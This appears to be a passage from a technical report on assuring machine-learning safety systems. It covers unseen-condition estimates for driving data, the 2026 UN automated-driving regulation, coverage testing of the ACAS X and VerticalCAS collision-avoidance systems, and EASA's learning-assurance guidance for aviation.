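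As with Waymo's database, the result depends on how broadly the operator defines a type. If the definition includes the exact speed and position of every vehicle, each conflict becomes its own type and the estimated chance of a new type is 100%. The operator should choose the definition before counting and make it fine enough to separate scenes in which the car might behave differently.

Developers could use the same formula to estimate how often a car will meet unseen combinations. Suppose they label 10,000 randomly sampled training scenes by light, road type and road user, and 40 combinations of the three occur exactly once. About 0.4% of new scenes should then contain a combination missing from the sample. Developers can repeat the count for each factor separately to see how much of this comes from unseen values. If every kind of light, road and road user occurs many times, nearly all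 of the 0.4% comes from familiar values in new combinations. The estimate fails if the developers have deliberately added rare scenes to the training set, so they should count combinations in ordinary recordings before adding any.

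## The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving systems

ISO 21448 lets developers choose how to argue that they have tested enough. Under new UN rules, an outside assessor can check that argument and run some tests too. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26, on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

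Testing unseen combinations depends largely on whether the assessor can stage a scene that the maker did not expect, such as a pedestrian on an unlit road in the rain. The draft guidance lets the assessor choose the scenes, but published summaries of it include no rule on whether the maker learns of them beforehand.

### Two instruments with different legal force

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. When an authority in one country grants a manufacturer approval, the other countries that apply the regulation accept it.

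The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement and does not directly bind manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is supposed to begin the process of adopting some or all of the text into national law. A member that decides it cannot do so sends WP.29 its reasons in writing. The United States is a member. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in after the vehicles are on the road.

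Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member states of it on 30 July, and they have six months from then to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. It will then bind every member of the 1958 agreement except those that have objected or have declared that they will not apply it yet. UN News had expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the vote.

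Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the US all support the rules, according to UN News. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, China's delegate told a WP.29 working party that her country's regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. In the US, NHTSA has begun updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. American manufacturers may therefore wait a long time for a binding version, and may never get one.

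### The evidence a maker has to supply

In March 2026, a Japanese delegate who co-chaired the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

The safety management system, which an auditor checks, covers how the company finds and controls risks throughout the life of the automated driving system. The safety case covers a particular driving feature within its operational design domain (ODD). The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supports requiring both, because software updates and new operating areas can invalidate an old safety argument. For instance, if the urban taxi's maker extended the service to unlit suburbs, tests on lit streets would no longer be enough.

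The safety case has to meet a very general standard. The draft released for comment in January required the system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and stated that its driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the US, objects that nobody has defined how to measure such a driver's performance. It also argues that a flat ban on causing collisions ignores blocked sensors and stopping distances.

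GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed answer to the first objection. Manufacturers would explain how they define the careful driver, and no method would be considered better than another. Waymo could presumably use NIEON, its simulated attentive driver, while a competitor used one that reacts more slowly. Both could pass, but their results would not be comparable.

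The maker must support the safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. SAE International has proposed guidance for collisions that happen during these tests or the assessor's tests. The maker would have to find the root cause and, if its system contributed, show before approval how it had dealt with the problem. Finding the cause would be valuable after a failed test, because the fix for a missed pedestrian depends on whether darkness, rain or the two together caused the failure.

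Once the car is on sale, the maker must notify the authority promptly of critical events, report significant ones soon afterwards, and send periodic reports on wider trends. The car must also have a system that stores safety-relevant data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the reporting threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports wants more information, including the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. The reports would also have to show how often the cars drove in each combination of conditions, such as rain on unlit roads, to reveal which combinations they handle poorly.

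Monitoring can also pick up warning signs before a crash. The European Commission tested two such indicators on an American data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance, the better of the two, would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It could show that a fleet follows too closely on wet nights before anyone is hurt, but it would help little with a pedestrian who steps out from the kerb.

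### Covering the ODD and its combinations

The regulation has the assessor consider how well the maker's tests cover the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal for interpreting that provision, under which the assessor can judge coverage by four items "and their interdependencies":

- the operational environment
- the driving skills that the system needs
- the type of scenario
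- compliance with the rules of the road

A footnote adds that no single item is enough to document coverage robustly.

The taxi, for example, might have to yield (the skill) to a pedestrian who has right of way (the rule) and emerges from between parked cars (the scenario type) on an unlit urban street in the rain (the environment). Because the proposal mentions interdependencies, an assessor has grounds to ask about all four together. This is closer to requiring tests of combinations than the optional notes in the ISO standard are.

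The summary gives no minimum, though. If each of the four items had ten values, ten scenes could include every value once. Covering every pair of values would take at least 100 scenes, and covering every combination of all four would take 10,000. A maker could describe any of these as coverage of the ODD, and the assessor would have to decide whether it was sufficient.

Another proposal, from WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, would have makers state the links between "attributes and their respective values" when they describe the ODD. The earlier wording mentioned only links between parameters. Attributes are what this report calls factors. The taxi's ODD could then include rain and unlit roads but exclude rain on unlit roads. This makes the safety claim more precise, but it also allows a maker to exclude a combination that the taxi fails. If the ODD excludes rain on unlit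 roads, the assessor should test what the taxi does when rain starts while it is on one.

Annex 5 of the draft regulation lists the behaviours of other road users. Experts at a May 2026 meeting noted that it describes animals in as much detail as pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A coverage count based on that list would therefore include animals. Some experts at the meeting responded to a proposal to formally classify animals as road users by asking whether cars would have to respond to insects. The group postponed the decision.

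The guidance is weak on how many tests are enough. For tests of the fallback, in which the system hands over control or brings the car to a safe state, the Commission's revised text drops references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and instead encourages makers to justify the number of scenarios they ran. A maker could offer reasons for 30 runs as easily as for 3,000, although 30 passes are much weaker evidence. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal to delete the guidance on judging how critical a scenario is, because the experts failed to agree on it.

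The four coverage items describe the tests but do not compare them with the training data. An assessor using only these items could confirm that the maker had tested the taxi with pedestrians on wet, unlit streets, but not that this combination was missing from training. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would cover the data a company uses and how it develops and checks its models. This system could help assessors obtain an inventory of training conditions, but the Netherlands favours organisational processes and wants to avoid product-specific tests of the AI.

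### Showing that a simulation is credible

Regulators were already planning to rely on simulation in January 2020, when Balcombe (2020) presented the options for certifying automated vehicles at the International Telecommunication Union. He argued that a regulation could not define track tests for every pairing of a driving system with an ODD, because it would need continual updating. Tests on public roads could not replace track tests, since a tester can rarely make real traffic match a chosen scenario. Under the plan, manufacturers would run scenarios from a shared database in simulators they chose, and regulators might set the methods for validating those simulators.

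The adopted rules likewise require makers to show that their test environments are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls these requirements "extremely prescriptive" and complains that they sometimes extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also objects that the draft has no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a maker cannot tell when it has finished.

The assessor can also run confirmatory tests in simulation, but the Commission's proposed guidance expects these tests to stay within the scope and capability of the maker's toolchain, the linked programs that model the car, its sensors and the traffic. This could seriously restrict the testing of unseen combinations. Suppose the maker has compared its simulated camera with a real one on dry, unlit roads and on wet roads by day. Those comparisons cover darkness and wet roads separately, so they don't show that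 the toolchain can simulate a wet road at night, where headlights reflect off the water and can hide a pedestrian.

The maker could close the gap by staging some wet night scenes on a track, repeating them in simulation and comparing the camera images and the car's behaviour. If the results match, the assessor can use the simulator to vary the pedestrian's speed, clothing and starting point. Otherwise, the assessor has to test that combination on a track.

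This kind of comparison is better evidence than a list of staff qualifications, so the industry's complaint is partly fair. But the people who build the simulator decide which effects to include, so an assessor has good reason to ask whether they understand wet-road optics. WP.29 has not settled this question for its other regulations either. A workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones discussed a proposal based on Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the workshop left open the levels of credibility, the safety margins and the qualifications that authorities need.

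### Who chooses the confirmatory tests

A confirmatory test checks the maker's evidence. Under the Commission's proposed guidance, the assessor selects the scenarios and may draw on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor who read that the taxi handles pedestrians in all permitted weather could test that claim with a pedestrian in rain and darkness.

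One SAE proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor identify situations missing from the maker's evidence and decide whether the maker's scenarios or conditions needed variations. The assessor would then tell the maker what was missing and request more test evidence "under agreed upon protocols". GlobalAutoRegs does not record the proposal's adoption.

The maker would run these additional scenes itself, so it would know them beforehand. The scenes could still reveal a failure, but the maker could adjust the software before submitting the results. They would be held-out probes only if the maker had to submit a fixed software version before learning which scenes the assessor wanted.

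The summaries include no rule on whether the assessor must tell the maker which scenes it has chosen for the confirmatory tests or must keep them secret, so national authorities may follow different practices. Some notice is hard to avoid on a track, because staff need time to prepare dummies and check that a scene is safe. But the assessor could announce only that the tests will involve pedestrians, then choose the lighting, the weather and the moment of crossing on the day.

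Another SAE proposal would narrow the purpose of these tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it describes confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the maker's own testing. An assessor who followed this strictly might mostly repeat the maker's scenes. Matching results would show that the maker had reported its results honestly, but not how the taxi handles a combination the maker had overlooked.

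The guidance would not be binding. According to a proposed introduction, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it neither adds requirements nor limits existing ones, and its examples are not compulsory. An assessor can go further than the examples, and a maker can argue that they don't apply to its system. Consumer Reports lists confirmatory testing under the global text only as a possibility, so a country might approve a system on documents alone.

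### Fixed manoeuvres and scenes set by outsiders

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is much more specific. In its assessment of the tests, the UK government quotes the requirement that the system stop behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane at any speed up to its maximum. The system must also respond when a vehicle ahead slows, another cuts in or an obstacle suddenly appears.

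Some of the requirements come with numbers. In the version that Lexploria, a legal database, reproduces, the minimum following distance is

distance = speed × minimum time gap.

At 50 km/h (13.89 metres per second), the minimum time gap is 1.5 seconds, which is a distance of 20.8 metres. If an assessor measures 18 metres, the system fails, regardless of who made it or where it was tested.

These paragraphs describe what other road users do, without specifying light or weather. A system could meet them on a dry track by day and still fail to detect a stopped motorcycle on a wet road at night. For conditions the paragraphs do not specify, Regulation 157 applies the same loose standard as the new rules, that of a competent and careful human driver. Someone must therefore judge whether a system meets that standard, even though the regulation is built around set manoeuvres.

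The EU's regulation for fully automated vehicles combines performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's own documentation. According to its introduction, available on EUR-Lex, these systems are too complex for requirements and tests alone. The European Commission (2025) later issued guidance on the tests that the approval authority must conduct.

Someone other than the maker or a regulator can also set the test scenes. In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi tested 36 production cars with driver assistance in scenes it had set. An outside tester has no stake in a particular safety case and can put many makers' cars through the same scene, which Regulation 185 does not require. However, the results do not carry over directly to a driverless taxi, because driver assistance relies on a driver to take over.

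### Comparable tests or flexible ones

Fixed tests let buyers and regulators compare cars and let makers know what they have to achieve. But developers can prepare for them, so the tests become less informative over time, as Fail2Drive's public routes do. Case-by-case assessment avoids this and can target a particular system's weaknesses, but the result depends on how well the assessor chooses the scenes and interprets the system's responses.

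The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess these systems across the full range of real traffic. It wants objective, scenario-based metrics, partly because American safety standards must be measurable. Consumer Reports also wants objective criteria, but it insists on independent assessment too, without which a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". The two disagree mainly about who should assess the systems. The industry's doubt about outside testers is reasonable, but it is a better reason to train them than to leave the whole judgement to manufacturers.

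The assessor's skill affects other countries too, because members of the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. A manufacturer could have an incentive to apply to the authority that asks the easiest questions. The regulation has a provision on the competence of approval authorities. Switzerland asked whether it also covered authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere, and the UK's delegate replied that it covered only those that grant one. The least experienced authority that grants approvals could therefore set the effective standard for many countries.

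New driving systems may also make the documents harder to assess. Japan has asked WP.29's experts to consider systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It points out that outsiders have limited insight into how such a model decides, and that failures can be difficult to reproduce or trace to a cause. Assessors therefore learn less from a description of the design and have to rely more on tests. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK reported in September 2026 that some of Regulation 185's requirements have no specific provision for assessing them. WP.29's working party on automated vehicles has set up a workshop where authorities and industry can compare how they apply the rules.

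A regulator could combine the two approaches by publishing the manoeuvres and pass criteria but keeping the conditions secret until the test. If it listed 36 combinations of light, road surface and road user, and the assessor drew six at random on the day, a car that always fails in half of the 36 would have only about a 1% chance of avoiding all of those combinations. A car that fails in just one would have an 83% chance of avoiding it. Random draws are good at exposing a car that its maker prepared for only part of the list, but they can easily miss a single gap. To find such a gap, the assessor would need an inventory of the training data and the authority to add a scene with a combination missing from that data.

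## Aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS X and VerticalCAS

Nobody can list every condition a car will meet on public roads, so an assessor has to choose which factors to count. This is easier for two aircraft on a collision course, because a handful of numbers describes what the avoidance system responds to. In April 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) divided the ranges of these numbers into cells for VerticalCAS, a small example system that imitates the real system ACAS X, and counted how many cells their test data reached. The developers of ACAS X had relied mainly on simulating millions of encounters in proportion to how often they happen.

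### How the system picks a manoeuvre

A collision-avoidance system is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. It tracks the other aircraft, called the intruder, and predicts whether the two will pass too close. If so, it gives the pilot an advisory, such as to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Engineers judge these systems by near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than one in ten of these events is an actual collision.

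Airliners have carried a system called TCAS since the 1990s. It follows hand-written rules, projecting both aircraft forward in straight lines and choosing the mildest manoeuvre that keeps them far enough apart. ACAS X instead uses a table of expected penalties. Its designers divided encounters into discrete states and set a large penalty for a near collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier advisory. A program then worked backwards from the moment of potential collision to calculate the expected penalty for each advisory in each state, allowing for random movements by the intruder and slow reactions by the pilot. In flight, the system looks up its current state and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

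ACAS X has no training set that could lack combinations, because its table has an entry for every state. It can still fail on a combination if aircraft or pilots behave in ways that the designers modeled as very unlikely.

### Millions of simulated encounters

An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close together. Researchers built the main American model from encounters in nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They fitted one probability network to the starting conditions and another to the changes from each moment to the next. The networks preserve links between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. A computer creates a new encounter by drawing a starting condition from the first network and using the second to generate each later moment.

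*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the US Federal Aviation Administration's results for ACAS X. In the largest set, of 75.2 million encounters, the chance of a near collision was 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X, a reduction of 17%. The chance was about 20% lower with ACAS X in six million encounters from the radar-based model, and 54% lower in a much more dangerous set of 100,000. ACAS X also issued about half as many alerts as TCAS in a set built to compare alerting.

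Random sampling is slow to find rare failures because it produces mostly common encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that measuring a failure probability of one in a billion would take billions of simulated encounters. Testers can reduce this number by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and giving each a smaller weight in the result.

Flight tests are far too few to cover the untested combinations of conditions. During development, the ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters, mainly to check the simulations and to find problems with the alerts.

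### Searching for a likely near collision

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find rare failures directly, and tried it on prototypes of ACAS X. They simulated each encounter in one-second steps, and at each step, every simulated pilot who was not following an advisory flew with commands drawn at random from the encounter model. A search program controlled the random numbers, so it could replay a promising encounter and change what happened next.

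The program scored each run in three parts:

- a large reward for a near collision
- a penalty for the distance by which the aircraft missed, if there was no near collision
- a penalty for every unlikely step

The program then spent more runs on the choices that had scored well. The last penalty matters because almost any system will fail if another aircraft dives at it without warning. With it, the program looked for the most likely route to a failure.

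| Search | Starting encounters | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, both with ACAS X | 100 | 18 |
| Three aircraft, all with ACAS X | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails where TCAS copes | 2,700 | 28, from 10 starting encounters |
| TCAS fails where ACAS X copes | 2,700 | 39, from 22 starting encounters |

Lee and colleagues chose dangerous starting positions and the program then steered the simulations towards failure, so the 18 near collisions do not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time. Random simulation of the same kind of two-aircraft encounter found no near collisions in the same computing time. In the comparison with TCAS, the program kept up to ten runs from each start, so comparing the number of starting encounters (10 against 22) is fairer than comparing the number of runs (28 against 39).

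Several failures involved aircraft that crossed in altitude at the wrong moment. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory. In one case, the system told an aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft swapped altitudes before the pilot responded, so the climb began from below the intruder. The system then reversed its advice, but too late. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time. Lee and colleagues report that near collisions rarely had a single cause.

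The clearest failure caused by a combination of conditions required three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with one sending the other an instruction not to climb or not to descend. When there are three aircraft, one can receive contradictory instructions from the other two, and it then normally stays level while they go around it. The search found encounters in which all three received contradictory instructions, so none of them moved away. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

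Lee and colleagues judged nearly all the failures extremely rare in practice. Their simulation had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so they could not find failures that depend on sensor errors or pilots disobeying.

### From 55 million cells to 76,416

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, created VerticalCAS as an open-source example inspired by an early version of ACAS X. They calculated a cost table and trained neural networks to reproduce it in less memory, 103 kilobytes instead of 1.22 gigabytes. The networks chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

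In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used VerticalCAS to show how a developer could meet a European requirement to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). They describe VerticalCAS as a system under development to succeed TCAS, but that description fits ACAS X instead. They divided VerticalCAS's five variables into bins, with each combination of bins forming one cell.

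| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the bin counts in the first column gives 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues then fixed the intruder's vertical rate at level flight and ignored the previous advisory, which left 192,000 cells.

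They removed more cells with two rules. The first is an altitude limit. If the intruder stays level, the gap can close no faster than the aircraft's own maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. A near collision requires a gap of 100 feet or less at the closest approach, so the largest gap that could still become dangerous is

altitude limit = 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × remaining time.

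With 5 seconds left, the limit is about 367 feet, so an intruder 1,000 feet above cannot be a threat. The limit reaches 1,500 feet, the edge of the grid, at about 26 seconds, so with more time left than that, every altitude in the grid is relevant.

The second rule removes encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically, for example when the intruder is above and the other aircraft is descending. This halves the grid to 96,000 cells, and the altitude limit then reduces it to 76,416.

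### Which cells the recordings filled

Stefani and colleagues compared the grid with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The rows filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. The two rules left 76,416 cells, of which the rows filled 2,001, or 2.62%.

The nearly two million rows filled so few cells because they came from similar flights. The August follow-up, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), explains that the simulated encounters began about 55 seconds before the closest approach and that the aircraft started to avoid the intruder about 30 seconds before it. After that, the aircraft mostly settled into one of a few standard climbs or descents. Many rows also fall outside the grid because they record moments after the aircraft had passed each other.

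The data covered single values much better than combinations. In the August study, which used 100 bins for each variable and slightly different ranges, the rows filled every bin for time, 90% for relative altitude and 64% for the aircraft's own vertical rate. If the rows had included every combination of these filled bins, they would have covered about 58% of all combinations. Most of the empty cells are therefore probably new combinations of values that each appear in the data.

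The recorded flights never reached these combinations, but a network may still have trained on them, because Julian and Kochenderfer trained their networks on a table that covers the input space systematically. The original table stops at 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, while the April grid runs to 60. If the networks in the German study kept the original limit, the 32,000 remaining cells beyond 40 seconds would be an exception, since they contain times that the networks were not trained on.

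### Turning an empty cell into a test

The researchers' program lists the empty cells. A tester can convert each cell back into physical values, simulate an encounter that passes through it, add the results to the data and repeat the count.

Suppose one empty cell has the intruder 300 to 330 feet above, the aircraft climbing at 1,400 to 1,600 feet per minute, and 15 to 16 seconds left. To test whether VerticalCAS prevents a near collision there, the tester could start a simulation in the middle of the cell, with a gap of 315 feet, a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, and 15.5 seconds left. If nobody acted, the aircraft would climb about 388 feet before the closest approach and pass roughly 73 feet above the intruder, which is a near collision if they are also close horizontally.

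A one-minute run passes through roughly 60 cells, so filling the grid would take well over a thousand runs, which is a modest number for a simulator. But to start each run, the tester also has to choose a previous advisory and a vertical rate for the intruder, because the cell specifies neither.

### Whether the smaller grid is still safe

Stefani and colleagues claim that their method discards no safety-relevant combination, and they support this with two rules based on the physics of motion. Those rules made the grid only 2.5 times smaller. Most of the reduction came from fixing the intruder's vertical rate and ignoring the previous advisory, which made the grid 288 times smaller. The recordings covered between 0.01% and 0.11% of the original 55,296,000 cells, depending on how many different previous advisories occurred in each filled cell.

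The researchers ignored the previous advisory because it keeps the advice consistent over time and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. However, VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, so a single test can fill a cell while leaving eight networks untested there.

Direct evidence also shows that the previous advisory affects safety. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports a collision-avoidance network that gave an unsafe order to descend just after advising a climb. In the model used in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), the previous advisory also affects how the aircraft moves, because the pilot is still following it when a new one arrives. Two encounters with the same positions and speeds can therefore end differently if their previous advisories differ.

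Fixing the intruder in level flight is reasonable for a demonstration, and Stefani and colleagues explain how to adjust the altitude limit if the intruder can climb or descend. If both aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit at 5 seconds rises from 367 to 633 feet. Some of the failures Lee and colleagues found involved vertical rates above 4,200 feet per minute, which are outside the grid. The networks in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), another study of VerticalCAS, take the intruder's vertical rate as an input, so a grid for them would have to include that rate.

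The rule that removes cells where the aircraft are moving apart can remove near collisions, even if the intruder stays level. Suppose the intruder is 45 feet above, the aircraft is descending at 100 feet per minute, and 10 seconds remain. The rule removes this cell because the gap is growing, but the gap reaches only 62 feet, which is still a near collision if the aircraft are close horizontally. About 470 of the removed cells are like this one, judging by the midpoint of each cell. Keeping every cell in which the gap would still be under 100 feet at the closest approach would fix this with little extra work.

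Wrong advice can also turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one. In one of the TCAS failures that Lee and colleagues found, two aircraft had crossed in altitude and were starting to separate when TCAS told them to cross again. They did, then crossed a third time after a reversal and nearly collided. Unlike in the German study, both aircraft were changing altitude, but a test that leaves out separating aircraft cannot detect this kind of mistake. The rules removed 4,454 of the 6,455 filled cells in the German data, so the simulated aircraft often entered the removed cells.

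The altitude limit is sound for a level intruder that crosses the aircraft's path and flies away. It is less safe if the two fly in the same direction at the same speed, because they can stay close horizontally. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for this by continuing their analysis until the results stopped changing, 29 seconds after the aircraft lost horizontal separation.

### Why filling a cell is not enough

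Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains one data point, regardless of how the system performed there. They acknowledge that this shows only that a test reached the cell. Even a successful test would be weak evidence about the rest of the cell. At the 95% confidence level used for the 3/n bound, one pass at a random point rules out only failure rates above 95%.

Further runs would have to start from different points within the cell, especially near a boundary where the network switches from "climb" to "descend".

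For networks this small, a mathematical check can replace sampling. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the encounters into 653,600 cells and used a verification program to find every advisory the nine networks could give within each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. With a level intruder and a pilot who responds promptly and accelerates close to the expected amount, no near collision was possible. When they allowed the pilot a three-second delay, the method could no longer guarantee this because the networks might keep reversing their advice, but preventing a second reversal restored the guarantee.

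Such a guarantee covers every point in the grid, but it holds only if the assumptions about motion are true. The real system is also harder to verify. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) counts over 29 million regions in the core ACAS X table and at least half a trillion cases, and calls direct verification infeasible. The researchers instead proved which advisories are safe in which regions of a simpler model.

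### Every cell or the most common ones

Stefani and colleagues require a test in every remaining cell, however unlikely, whereas most tests from the encounter models behind ACAS X cover the situations aircraft meet most often.

Exhaustive coverage catches rare situations that the system always gets wrong, which even a very large random test set can miss. It also doesn't depend on data from past traffic. Katz and colleagues note that there may be too little data to model encounters with new types of aircraft, so developers have to rely on expert judgement. Testers and regulators can also use a list of empty cells to check clearly whether the work is finished, provided they agree on the grid.

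The argument for testing by frequency is that a count of failed cells, like a count of failed driving scenarios, does not give the overall risk unless each is weighted by how often it occurs. Frequencies also help designers decide what to fix. Lee and colleagues explain that ACAS X could respond earlier to a possible sudden manoeuvre, but it would then issue more alerts in ordinary flight. Unnecessary alerts distract pilots and can make them trust the system less. Stefani and colleagues themselves recognise that equal weighting can direct effort towards improbable situations, and they would let developers drop some of these if the certification authority agreed.

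Their August study treats the two aims as separate requirements and checks the frequencies first. The rows filled 90% of the altitude bins but did not match the target frequencies, so one check cannot replace the other. Most rows had the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other in altitude, while the target was a wider bell curve. The researchers had assumed that curve rather than measured it from real traffic, so the mismatch does not show that the data are unrealistic.

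Developers can test every cell and take the weights from an encounter model. The weights would be least reliable for the rarest cells, which have few or no examples in the radar tracks. If the system fails in one of those cells, adaptive stress testing could search for a plausible way for two aircraft to reach it.

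## Aviation assurance rules for machine learning

DLR's grid was meant to satisfy a requirement from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe. EASA wrote separate guidance for machine learning because the established way of checking flight software reveals little about a trained network. Under that guidance, developers show that their data and tests cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), but they do not have to withhold any combination of conditions from training and then test the system on it.

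### Why one test can cover a whole network

Developers of conventional flight software follow the DO-178C standard. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, write tests from the requirements, and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Code that no test reached indicates that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code serves no purpose.

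The strictest form of coverage applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. For example, a program might extend the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft stay on the ground after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttles are idle. Developers would have to show that each of these two conditions independently affects whether the spoilers extend.

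| Test | Wheels on the ground | Throttles idle | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, yet their outcomes differ, so the wheel condition affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the throttles. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the spoilers would wrongly extend in tests 2 and 3. With this method, ten conditions need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

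Now suppose a camera system has to find the runway. For pictures that contain one, its network in effect calculates

score = 1 − 0.4 × night − 0.4 × rain,

where night and rain are each 0 or 1, and the system reports a runway if the score is above 0.5. The score is 1 on a dry day and 0.6 on a dry night or a rainy day, so the system finds the runway. On a rainy night it is 0.2, and the system misses it.

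Processing a single picture from a dry day executes every multiplication and addition in this calculation, and a second picture, of an empty field, checks the comparison with 0.5. Structural coverage is then complete, even though nobody has tested rain or darkness, alone or together. Rain and darkness only change the numbers that pass through the code, whereas the spoiler program's two conditions are written into its code as a decision.

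Real networks have far more weights and no readable formula. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can produce 100% structural coverage. They add that people cannot interpret the individual weights, which also limits tracing. For example, an engineer cannot identify which weights implement the requirement "find the runway in rain".

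### Covering the ODD in pairs

EASA's alternative is "learning assurance", or evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. EASA described it in a March 2024 concept paper for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The paper, which is not binding, lists numbered objectives and, for most of them, "anticipated means of compliance", the methods EASA expects to accept.

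Under objective DM-08, developers confirm at the end of the process that they defined the ODD properly and that their data sets suit it. This includes checking that the test data are complete, meaning they have enough examples throughout the ODD, and representative, meaning their mix of conditions is close to that of real operations.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict, because a representative set may contain no examples of a rare combination. If developers add some for completeness, they have to weight the results to estimate the failure rate in service, as with rare driving scenarios.

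One way EASA suggests checking completeness is to divide the ODD into cells and count the examples in each, as DLR did for VerticalCAS. The paper leaves the cell size and the number of examples per cell to developers.

Under Objective LM-16, developers confirm that they have finished verifying the trained network. The anticipated means of compliance include evaluating its performance with "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". This goes further than ISO 21448, in which combinatorial testing is only optional.

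The wording is ambiguous because a parameter is a factor, not a value. A developer might vary both factors in a pair and claim to have covered it, without testing every pair of their values. Covering every pair of values would be more useful and still much less demanding than filling every cell. VerticalCAS's first grid had 55 million cells but only 19,280 pairs of bins.

EASA also sets no pass mark for individual pairs of values. If a test set uses all four values of every factor equally often, a given pair occurs in about one scene in 16. A network that fails in every scene with that pair and no others would still be right in 94% of scenes. Developers therefore need to report results for each pair.

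All these counts depend on the list of factors. EASA expects experts to review the factors, their ranges and how they depend on one another, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that developers get no further guidance on defining an ODD. The concept paper uses the term "novelty" for a case that fits every listed range but would have fallen outside the ODD if developers had listed another factor. For example, an ODD that lists light and weather but not runway markings would appear to include a runway whose markings are painted over.

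### Independent test data and corner cases

For safety-related systems, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the training data. The test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. For less critical systems, EASA may accept some overlap.

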